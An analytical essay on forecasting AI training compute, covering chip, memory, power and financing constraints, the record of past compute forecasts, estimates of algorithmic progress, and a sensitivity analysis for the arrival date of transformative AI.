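Spending on the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year, faster than spending on chips. Multiplying this by 1.49 gives the 5-fold annual growth in training compute. That growth in compute comes from more chips, faster chips and longer runs. The number of chips in leading AI supercomputers grew 1.6-fold a year and their total performance 2.5-fold, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, a summary of the study *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has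 grown faster, doubling every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The length of training runs has also grown 1.4-fold a year. Larger sites and longer runs account for 4.6-fold annual growth, most of the 5-fold trend.

### Why runs will stop getting longer

A developer can increase training compute without buying more chips by running its existing ones for longer. But a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods, so beyond some training length it is better to wait.

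Suppose that a run has to finish on a fixed date and keeps the chips and methods it started with. If these improve at a combined continuous rate g per year, a run that lasts L years achieves effective compute proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times, so g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90% interval is 6 to 14 months, mainly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. If algorithms became 6 times as efficient each year, the best length would be less than six months.

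On current trends, the largest runs will reach the limit in May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster to compensate. A developer may also have a bigger budget later, which is another reason to wait, but the model leaves this out. Epoch AI thinks budget growth matters less now because developers can add new chips to a run in progress.

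### How long one run can outgrow the supply

If the largest training run grows 5-fold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.5-fold, the share of those chips that the run needs doubles every year. GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 275,000 H100e for 100 days at 40% utilization. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025, and 2.5-fold growth would make that 40 million by the end of 2026, so the run would need only 0.7% of them.

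The table continues the 5-fold trend under two assumptions about supply. In the last column, spending stays at its 2026 level, so each year's new chips provide only 1.49 times as much compute as the previous year's, because of the gain in performance per dollar.

| End of | Largest run, FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days | Share if supply grows 2.5-fold | Share if spending is flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
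| 2026 | 9.4 × 10^26 | 0.28 million | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2027 | 4.7 × 10^27 | 1.4 million | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 2028 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 6.9 million | 2.8% | 5% |
| 2029 | 1.2 × 10^29 | 34 million | 5.5% | 16% |
| 2030 | 5.9 × 10^29 | 170 million | 11% | 53% |

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 11% of the world's running chips for everything it did. Even if supply keeps growing at its current rate, a single training run in 2030 would take up about the same share, leaving a company with that share no chips for customers or experiments. Running for nearly nine months instead of 100 days would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.6, which would delay the problem by a little over a year.

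Developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips, as they have been doing. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the supply and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. If the total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in under three years. After that, a developer could not make its compute grow much faster than the world's, however much money it raised.

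The supply estimate in the 2.5-fold column is also optimistic, because it requires spending to keep growing 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI expected annual spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years of 1.7-fold growth would bring it to about $8 trillion. Unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster, supply will probably fall between the two columns, and 5-fold growth in training runs will end before 2030.

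### Why the estimate of supply growth fell

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, and in October it published an estimate of 2.5-fold. Most of the difference comes from the starting date. The January estimate was a trend fitted to quarterly sales since 2022, so it included 2023, when sales of computing power grew about 6-fold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The October estimate starts in 2024. The two estimates are consistent, because one year of 6-fold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages just over 3.3-fold a year.

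Nvidia's revenue from computing products also surged, rising 3.4-fold in the year to January 2024 and 2.6-fold in the following year, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant. Any slowdown could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, because the company had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026. The lower rate is the better one to extrapolate, since nobody expects the 2023 surge to repeat. After four years, growth of 3.3-fold a year would give three times as much new capacity per quarter as growth of 2.5-fold a year.

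### Packaging, memory and chipmaking

Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024, is the best-known study of the physical limits. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 5,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, would probably be possible by 2030. In its projections, electric power becomes the limit first and chip production next, while training data and delays in communication between chips seem less restrictive.

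Such a run would need almost 20 million H100e. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to be about 100 million H100e. The study projected that production of AI chips would grow by 30% to 100% a year, not counting improvements in each chip, and identified two bottlenecks.

**Advanced packaging** joins the logic chip and its memory closely enough for data to move quickly between them. The main supplier, TSMC, could package about 14,000 to 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month at the end of 2023. It expected to reach 33,000 to 35,000 a month by the end of 2024 and then grow 60% a year through 2026, to nearly 90,000 a month. The factories need complex equipment from many vendors and specially trained staff, so money alone can't expand them quickly. In June 2026, Enverus, an energy research firm, still considered packaging the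 main near-term bottleneck, according to EnergyNow (2026).

**High-bandwidth memory** consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the logic. In 2024 manufacturers had nearly sold out until 2026, and were expanding mainly by converting production lines for ordinary memory. This has since become a problem for the whole electronics industry. Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution!* (2026) summarizes the views of Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, who says high-bandwidth memory uses about four times as much wafer as ordinary memory. Patel expected memory to take 30% of large technology companies' capital spending in 2026 and the shortage to halve smartphone shipments. Digitimes gives a forecast that the memory market will triple in value in one year, from $151 billion to $464 billion. Manufacturers can't triple their output that fast, so higher prices must account for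 much of the increase, and a dollar of AI spending buys less memory.

The 2024 study found that the supply of wafers themselves was unlikely to be a problem soon, because H100s needed only about 5% of TSMC's capacity in the relevant process. By March 2026, Patel thought the bottleneck was moving from packaging back to chipmaking, specifically to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very complex machines to print the finest patterns on a chip. Enverus estimates that AI accounted for 20% to 25% of the world's EUV work in 2025. This measure differs from the study's 5%, but AI's share is clearly no longer minor. AI companies can still outbid makers of phones and laptops for some of the remaining capacity. After that, chip production can grow only as fast as new EUV machines arrive.

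### Power and construction time

The study estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, whose cluster needed 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute, but its chips would be 4 times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and the run would last 3 times as long. Together, these three factors would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, later estimated 4 to 16 GW.

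The study's estimate of available power started from forecasts by utilities and analysts. American data centers would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would need 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI, and one company could use about 8 GW of that for a single training run.

This part of the forecast was too cautious. According to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI, the world had about 30 GW of AI data centers by the beginning of 2026. Even if only two-thirds of this was in the United States, the country had 20 GW five years before the study expected it to have 30 GW. The power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that rate, it would grow from about 1 GW in 2026 to 5 GW around the end of 2028, reaching the top of the study's range for a single campus in 2030.

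Electricity costs little compared with the chips. The study estimated that building and fueling gas power plants for a developer's H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the hardware. Getting the power quickly is harder than paying for it. A gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, but connecting a new plant to the American grid takes about five, and building a new transmission line takes about ten. Patel doesn't consider power the ultimate constraint because developers can find workarounds, such as generators adapted from aircraft engines. Others do, and the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* concludes that bottlenecks across the supply chain have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely. So far developers have added power faster than utilities planned for, which favors Patel's view, but the largest sites have only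 a fifth of the power that the campuses imagined for 2030 would need.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so most of the very large sites that will open by the end of 2028 must already be under construction. This makes forecasts for the next two years much more reliable than forecasts for 2030. Meta's Hyperion site should have 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028, two and a half times the capacity of today's largest site. If the capacity of the largest site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6 million by then, so growth is about to slow unless another site overtakes Hyperion.

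### Spending more than comes in

Wall Street's forecast for the hyperscalers' 2026 capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Until recently these companies paid for data centers out of operating cash flow, the money their businesses bring in before investment. But this cash flow has grown 23% a year, while capital spending has grown 70%. Epoch AI extended both trends in June and projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

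Oracle was already spending more cash than it brought in, and Amazon was reaching that point. Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027, and Microsoft in 2028. At Amazon, the cash left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though operating cash flow rose 30%.

The companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a data center over its life. They can also draw on savings. But if both trends continued, outside money would have to cover 28% of capital spending one year after the crossing, 48% after two years and 62% after three.

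The five companies had raised $255 billion from investors in debt and new shares by early June 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet alone raised $85 billion in equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

### How Anthropic borrowed nearly $50 billion

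AI developers have less cash than the hyperscalers and have to borrow against future revenue. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this worked for Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion infrastructure program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion.

Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy the chips. It buys more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems in stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the systems sold. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Most of this protected debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors who lent the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection required 8.5% and are repaid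 last.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of data centers, which Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack doesn't pay. The debt for chips and buildings together comes to about $45 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the full cost of a gigawatt at up to $50 billion, so Anthropic needed very little cash of its own.

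Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. There is good evidence for this when a developer has strong suppliers backing it, but The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in an article introducing executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. Those companies rent out chips and must borrow to buy them, usually without Google or Broadcom promising to cover the losses.

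But the arrangement also concentrates risk. Broadcom profits when Anthropic leases more TPUs, and its guarantee helps Anthropic lease them. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose sales and have to pay Anthropic's lenders just when used TPUs would sell for the least.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became more doubtful in autumn 2026. An index of chip companies' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares and may make lenders more cautious.

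On November 26 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank worries that trouble in one place is now more likely to spread. It expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) reports that the Bank puts these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion once leases, purchase commitments and guarantees are included. The Bank also thinks that share prices still look high on some measures, even after the fall, and depend on AI companies earning the expected profits, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal (2026).

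Epoch AI's case study dates from August, before the fall, so it can't show whether investors would offer Anthropic the same terms today. A loss of confidence would take time to affect supply, because investors have already committed the money for Anthropic's chips, and the company that buys them will draw most of it by summer 2027. If lenders withdrew now, this would mainly affect sites due to open from 2028. Even then, the world's compute would keep growing, because buyers spending the same amount each year would still add chips, and better ones each year.

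### How the forecasts have done

The most detailed forecast to check is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which underlies the scenario *AI 2027*. *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock of compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year, with chip efficiency growing 1.35-fold and chip production 1.65-fold. Dean based the production figure on packaging and memory, expecting manufacturers to double capacity every year but lose some of the gain because newer chips are harder to make. The table compares this forecast and Epoch AI's 2024 study with later estimates. The study didn't give a figure for 2026, so the table extrapolates from Llama 3.1 405B using the study's assumption of 4-fold annual growth.

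| Forecast | Quantity | Predicted | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Largest training run, September 2026 | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Dean, 2025 | AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Dean, 2025 | Power of AI data centers, end of 2025 | 15 GW | About 30 GW |
| Dean, 2025 | Spending on AI data centers, 2026 | $600 billion | Nearly $1 trillion a year |

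Both forecasts did well on compute. Dean also predicted 40 million H100e by the end of 2026. The total sold was 16 million in September 2025, and if the 2.6-fold annual growth reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* applies to that total, it passed 40 million in autumn 2026.

Dean's forecast of compute was roughly right, but the world used twice as much electricity as Dean predicted and spent much more. The power forecast allowed about 830 watts per H100e, while the servers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 needed over 1,000, not counting cooling. The buildout is therefore approaching the limits on power and money sooner than Dean assumed.

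The size of the largest training run is harder to judge. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* finds compute growth mostly on pace with the scenario, but suggests that nobody had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 contradicts this. Both organizations say developers disclose too little to be sure.

Forecasts for 2030 differ far more than those for the next two years. According to Europe 2031, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast implied 435 GW of AI compute by 2030. An earlier draft of the Europe 2031 page puts the group's revised figure at 300 GW. Europe 2031 projects about 370 GW by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold as EUV machines become the bottleneck. It calculates that half of the world's EUV capacity could produce 390 to 430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, so the projection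 is physically possible.

Enverus is much less optimistic, with a base case in which manufacturers produce 25 GW of AI chips a year by 2030. If they reached that rate immediately and kept it up from 2026 through 2030, they would produce 125 GW of chips. Doubling that to account for servers and cooling, then adding the 30 GW the world already had, gives 280 GW, which is still less than the AI Futures Project's revised figure. With a gradual increase, the total would be far lower. McKinsey's projection of 156 GW of data center demand by 2030, which The Information cites, is closer to Enverus's view. Anyone forecasting AI capabilities for 2030 has to choose between supply estimates that differ by a factor of two or three, even before allowing for a financial crisis or a war.

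## Combining requirement, supply and better algorithms into a date

To predict when transformative AI could arrive, forecasters need estimates of how much compute it requires, how much will be available, and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the requirement.

### The calculation

If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the wait is

years = log(required ÷ current) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

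The required and current amounts of compute must both assume the same year's algorithms. The yearly growth factor is the growth in training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Suppose a transformative model would need 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, a round number somewhat below Cotra's median. The gap is a factor of 3.3 × 10^9 (logarithm 9.52). If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year (logarithm 0.556), closing the gap takes about 17 years, until 2037. At 10.7-fold a year (logarithm 1.03), it takes about 9 years, until 2029.

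An error in the requirement or the supply shifts the date once, while an error in the growth rate adds up every year.

### Why the 2020 forecast was too late

Both growth rates appear in Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. The lower one is Alexander's figure for what Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected. The higher one comes from John Crox, who compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch AI's data in 2025. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computation but left out the growing length of training runs. Their big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, when Epoch AI put the real figure at 3.

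Changing only that input raises the growth rate from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold a year and moves the date in the example from 2037 to 2030. Changing the other inputs too moves it only one year earlier, so on these numbers Alexander is right to attribute most of the error to algorithmic progress. But Crox put growth in Davidson's model lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. With that figure, algorithms account for only about half of the shortfall, and slow growth in compute accounts for the rest.

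Cotra's own inputs, which Rose Hadshar compares with other forecasts in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, also imply slow growth. Cotra expected somebody to spend a billion dollars on a training run by 2025. After that, spending would double every 2.5 years on average, the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better methods would halve the requirement every 2 to 3.5 years. Together these give growth of 2.1- to 2.5-fold a year, or a factor of ten about every three years. That is why a requirement of 3 × 10^34 FLOP led to a median around 2050. Constant growth of 3.6-fold a year from 2020 would have met that requirement by 2040.

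Cotra took the rate of algorithmic progress mainly from a 2020 study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They retrained six models published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The compute needed therefore halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

Cotra then lowered this rate further, arguing that researchers can work directly on a benchmark score but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist. Her worry was sensible, but she should have raised the rate instead. Alexander cites later research in which efficiency improved much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the forecast.

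Davidson's model originally gave a date of about 2040, but Crox corrected its inputs and got about 2030. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP (with 2022 methods), judging that the models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which is much harder to check than a growth rate.

### What tournament forecasters expected

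In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events) and 89 experts answered questions about existential risks. Some of the questions closely matched the inputs to Cotra's model, so Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into it.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
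| Spending doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that compute is enough by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | 2050 | About 2090 |

The superforecasters did better than Cotra on algorithms, though their question concerned only image classification. They did much worse on spending, which made the biggest difference to the date. At typical rental prices, Grok 4's compute would have cost about $800 million in 2025, close to Cotra's forecast of $1 billion. Spending on the largest runs has doubled about every seven months. The superforecasters' doubling time of 8.4 years is an average up to 2050, so it could still prove correct, but only if spending almost stopped growing.

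Their skepticism went beyond the inputs to Cotra's model. With their numbers, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but when asked directly for the probability, they gave 3.75%. They defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year.

### Measuring progress in language models

Researchers express an improvement in methods as a compute-equivalent gain. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match the old one, the gain is 3. Retraining old models at full size would be too expensive, so most estimates come from comparing published models.

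In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 103 models that use the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 127 that don't. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size, its training data and its date. The compute needed for a given loss fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months. Epoch AI later widened the 95% interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

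The formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, objected that developers with more compute may also have better methods, in which case the formula can attribute results to the wrong cause. Ho accepted that the true rate could be as much as nine times lower.

A simpler approach is to choose a level of ability and track how the least compute used to reach it falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses this method to reach the estimate in its title. But only a few models reach any given level, so a single pair can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute; if that pace held for a year, efficiency would improve 240-million-fold.

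Catch-up rates also include gains that don't help the leading developer. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of its training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. A catch-up rate is useful for estimating how soon others can copy a transformative model, or how quickly a legal threshold goes out of date, but using it to forecast the first such model gives a date that is too early.

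In Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho guessed that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. One study in the review, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), puts models on a common scale by linking benchmarks they share. Its main method gives a 6-fold fall a year, and an alternative statistical fit gives 20-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) provides a separate check using prices, and finds that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. The fall is about 3-fold a year when the analysis includes only open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware. However, this concerns the efficiency of using models, which can improve at a different rate from the efficiency of training them.

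If efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho found this hard to believe because the models' designs aren't different enough to explain such a gain. Better training data could account for some of it, and so could methods that help more as compute grows.

### Better data, and gains that need scale

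For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the effect of data by training small models on combinations of public datasets and published training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and the newest recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Using both reduced it by a factor of only about 15, a third of what multiplying the two gains would give. The combined gain works out at 1.57-fold a year.

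They don't think this rate applies to the largest models. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered data, while many advances in design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible. The datasets were also mostly selected from the same web pages, and developers can't improve a fixed stock of text indefinitely by choosing from it more carefully.

The most direct evidence on scale comes from Gundlach and colleagues. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they trained transformers and LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced. For a loose performance target, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, and for a stricter one, 29 times less. They extrapolated this growing advantage to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023:

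- Switching from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- A better balance between model size and data saved 3.7.
- All the other improvements they counted saved 2.6.

Together, these improvements make models about 3,400 times as efficient as in 2012, a gain of 2.1-fold a year. At very small scale, they raise efficiency less than 100-fold.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which older method the new one is compared with. For example, the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over LSTMs grows about 63% a year simply because developers train them with more compute, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. A forecaster who uses LSTMs as the baseline could therefore project rapid algorithmic progress even if nobody invents new algorithms.

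The 352-fold figure is uncertain, however. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the figure depends on extrapolating their results over more than five orders of magnitude. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers matching AlexNet | 1.7× |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Small models with each year's recipe and data | 1.57× |
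| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss of published models | 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running open models | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | 6× |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each level | 60× |

The low estimates come mostly from experiments and the high ones from comparing finished models, which also benefit from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and copying. A central value of 3-fold is reasonable for dating the first transformative model, but anything from 2-fold to 10-fold is plausible.

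### If compute growth slows

The simplest forecast assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate whatever happens to compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption. They forecast METR's time horizon in four steps:

1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute.
2. Methods improve through experiments, and the scarce input to experiments is compute. Because ideas get harder to find, steady progress requires ever more experimental compute.
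3. Developers divide their research compute between experiments and training in fixed proportions.
4. From 2019 to 2025, both compute and the time horizon grew at constant rates.

It follows that

growth of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth of compute

where growth means the logarithm of the yearly factor. The time horizon rises by e percent when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the percentage gain in efficiency from 1% more experimental compute. Their estimate of e is about 0.45, and they cite an estimate of 0.95 for r, so e × (1 + r) is about 0.89. If compute grows 4-fold a year, the time horizon then doubles about every seven months, as it did in those years. If compute grows only 2-fold a year, each doubling takes about 14 months.

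A test of the first step compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in a family share the same methods, so differences between them come mainly from compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after correcting for each model's balance of size and data. The slope flattened slightly for the largest models.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's projection of its own spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks half of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. The delay for an 80% success rate is longer, at seven years, because models reach that rate later and more of the remaining progress has to happen during the slow period. If extra compute also becomes less useful, as the flattening slope suggests, delays grow further, from two years to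 seven for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate.

In a version where human researchers contribute to better methods, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main version.

### Does progress really follow compute?

Recent data don't fit strict proportionality. The time horizon now doubles about every four months, so by the formula compute would have to be growing about tenfold a year. But according to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Allowing for better performance per dollar, their compute is growing 4.5- to 6-fold a year.

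Reasoning models probably explain much of the difference. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Reasoning models appeared at around the same time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A new training technique can evidently speed up progress without a matching increase in compute.

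But developers may need a lot of compute to find and use such techniques. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Ho argues that reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. So the assumption that algorithmic progress depends on compute is probably right in a weaker form. Slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress, but nobody knows by how much, and a good idea could make up for several years of slower growth.

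### When AI speeds up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues' model deliberately excludes the possibility of AI researchers continuing to improve methods on a fixed supply of chips. That possibility is central to Davidson's 2023 model and to GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), both models take the requirement for full automation from the biological anchors and divide AI research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do more of these tasks. This adds to total research effort, which improves methods and so raises effective compute again.

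Davidson's central estimate was that effective compute must grow 10,000-fold between AI that can do 20% of all economic tasks and AI that can do all of them. At a constant 10.7-fold a year, that would take almost four years. It takes less time if AI contributes more and more of the research, and this feedback moved the median date from 2053 in Cotra's model to 2043.

The pace of progress after full automation depends on the returns to research. Davidson assumed that doubling the cumulative research effort makes software about 2.4 times as efficient (1.25 doublings). If AI does the research, more efficient software lets the same chips do more research. When returns are above one doubling, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last, even with a fixed number of chips, but when they are lower, progress slows unless developers add chips. Some published estimates of the returns are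 above one doubling and others are below.

These estimates have errors in both directions. Some assume that software improves only threefold a year, and a higher rate would imply higher returns. But they also credit researchers with gains that may come from larger training runs, which automated researchers couldn't reproduce on the same chips. Ho thinks the second error makes runaway progress less likely, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year at about 15%. Another obstacle, raised by Phil Trammell in July 2026 and summarized in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, is that millions of AI researchers may struggle to divide up a problem and recombine their results.

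### Signs of a speedup in 2026

Most of the evidence concerns programming, or how much people think AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, possibly because they knew how often people overestimate the gain.

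METR's experiment with developers is little help, because it lost developers who didn't want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also changed who took part (METR, 2026). METR thought AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much. Records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex show a clearer change, though they cover only one project. According to Epoch AI, the share of working days on which contributors added code that represented very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

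Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of whether AI is speeding up its work. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that the company saw no significant speedup in its overall progress, though AI wrote most of its production code. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that in late November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains. His statement is more recent, but the newspaper gives no measurement to support it. Together with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, his statement is reason enough to include a speedup in a forecast, though its size remains a guess.

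### Running a sensitivity analysis

A forecaster should show how the date depends on the inputs by starting with a central case and changing one input at a time across the range the evidence allows. The central case here assumes that transformative AI requires 10^33 FLOP with 2020 methods, and it starts from GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Training compute grew about 3.6-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. If methods improve 3-fold a year, GPT-6 Astra's training compute is equivalent to about 7 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods, and effective compute grows 10.8-fold a year.

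| Change to the central case | Yearly growth | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8× | 3.1 | Autumn 2029 |
| Requirement is 10^31 FLOP | 10.8× | 1.1 | Autumn 2027 |
| Requirement is 10^35 FLOP | 10.8× | 5.0 | Autumn 2031 |
| Methods improve 2-fold a year since 2020 | 7.2× | 4.9 | Summer 2031 |
| Methods improve 10-fold a year since 2020 | 36× | 0 | Autumn 2026 |
| AI doubles the speed at which methods improve from now on | 32× | 2.1 | Autumn 2028 |
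| Compute grows 2-fold a year, methods unaffected | 6× | 4.1 | Autumn 2030 |
| Compute grows 2-fold a year, methods slow in proportion | 3.6× | 5.7 | Spring 2032 |

The rate of algorithmic progress affects the date in two ways, because it determines both how much effective compute has grown since 2020 and how fast it will grow from now on. At 10-fold a year, GPT-6 Astra would already meet the requirement of 10^33 FLOP. If progress has been that fast since 2020, the requirement is probably higher.

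Changing one input at a time makes the range look too narrow. The latest date in the table is 2032, but combining a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, methods that improve only 2-fold a year, and a slowdown in both compute and methods gives 2040. The usual solution is to give every input a probability distribution, draw a value from each, calculate the date and repeat this thousands of times. Inputs that depend on each other have to be drawn together. If slow compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, drawing the two independently will produce too few late dates.

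Cotra used a distribution for the requirement but fixed values for the price of computation and algorithmic progress. In a critique that Alexander quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued that the fixed values made her forecast overconfident. The forecast gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely.

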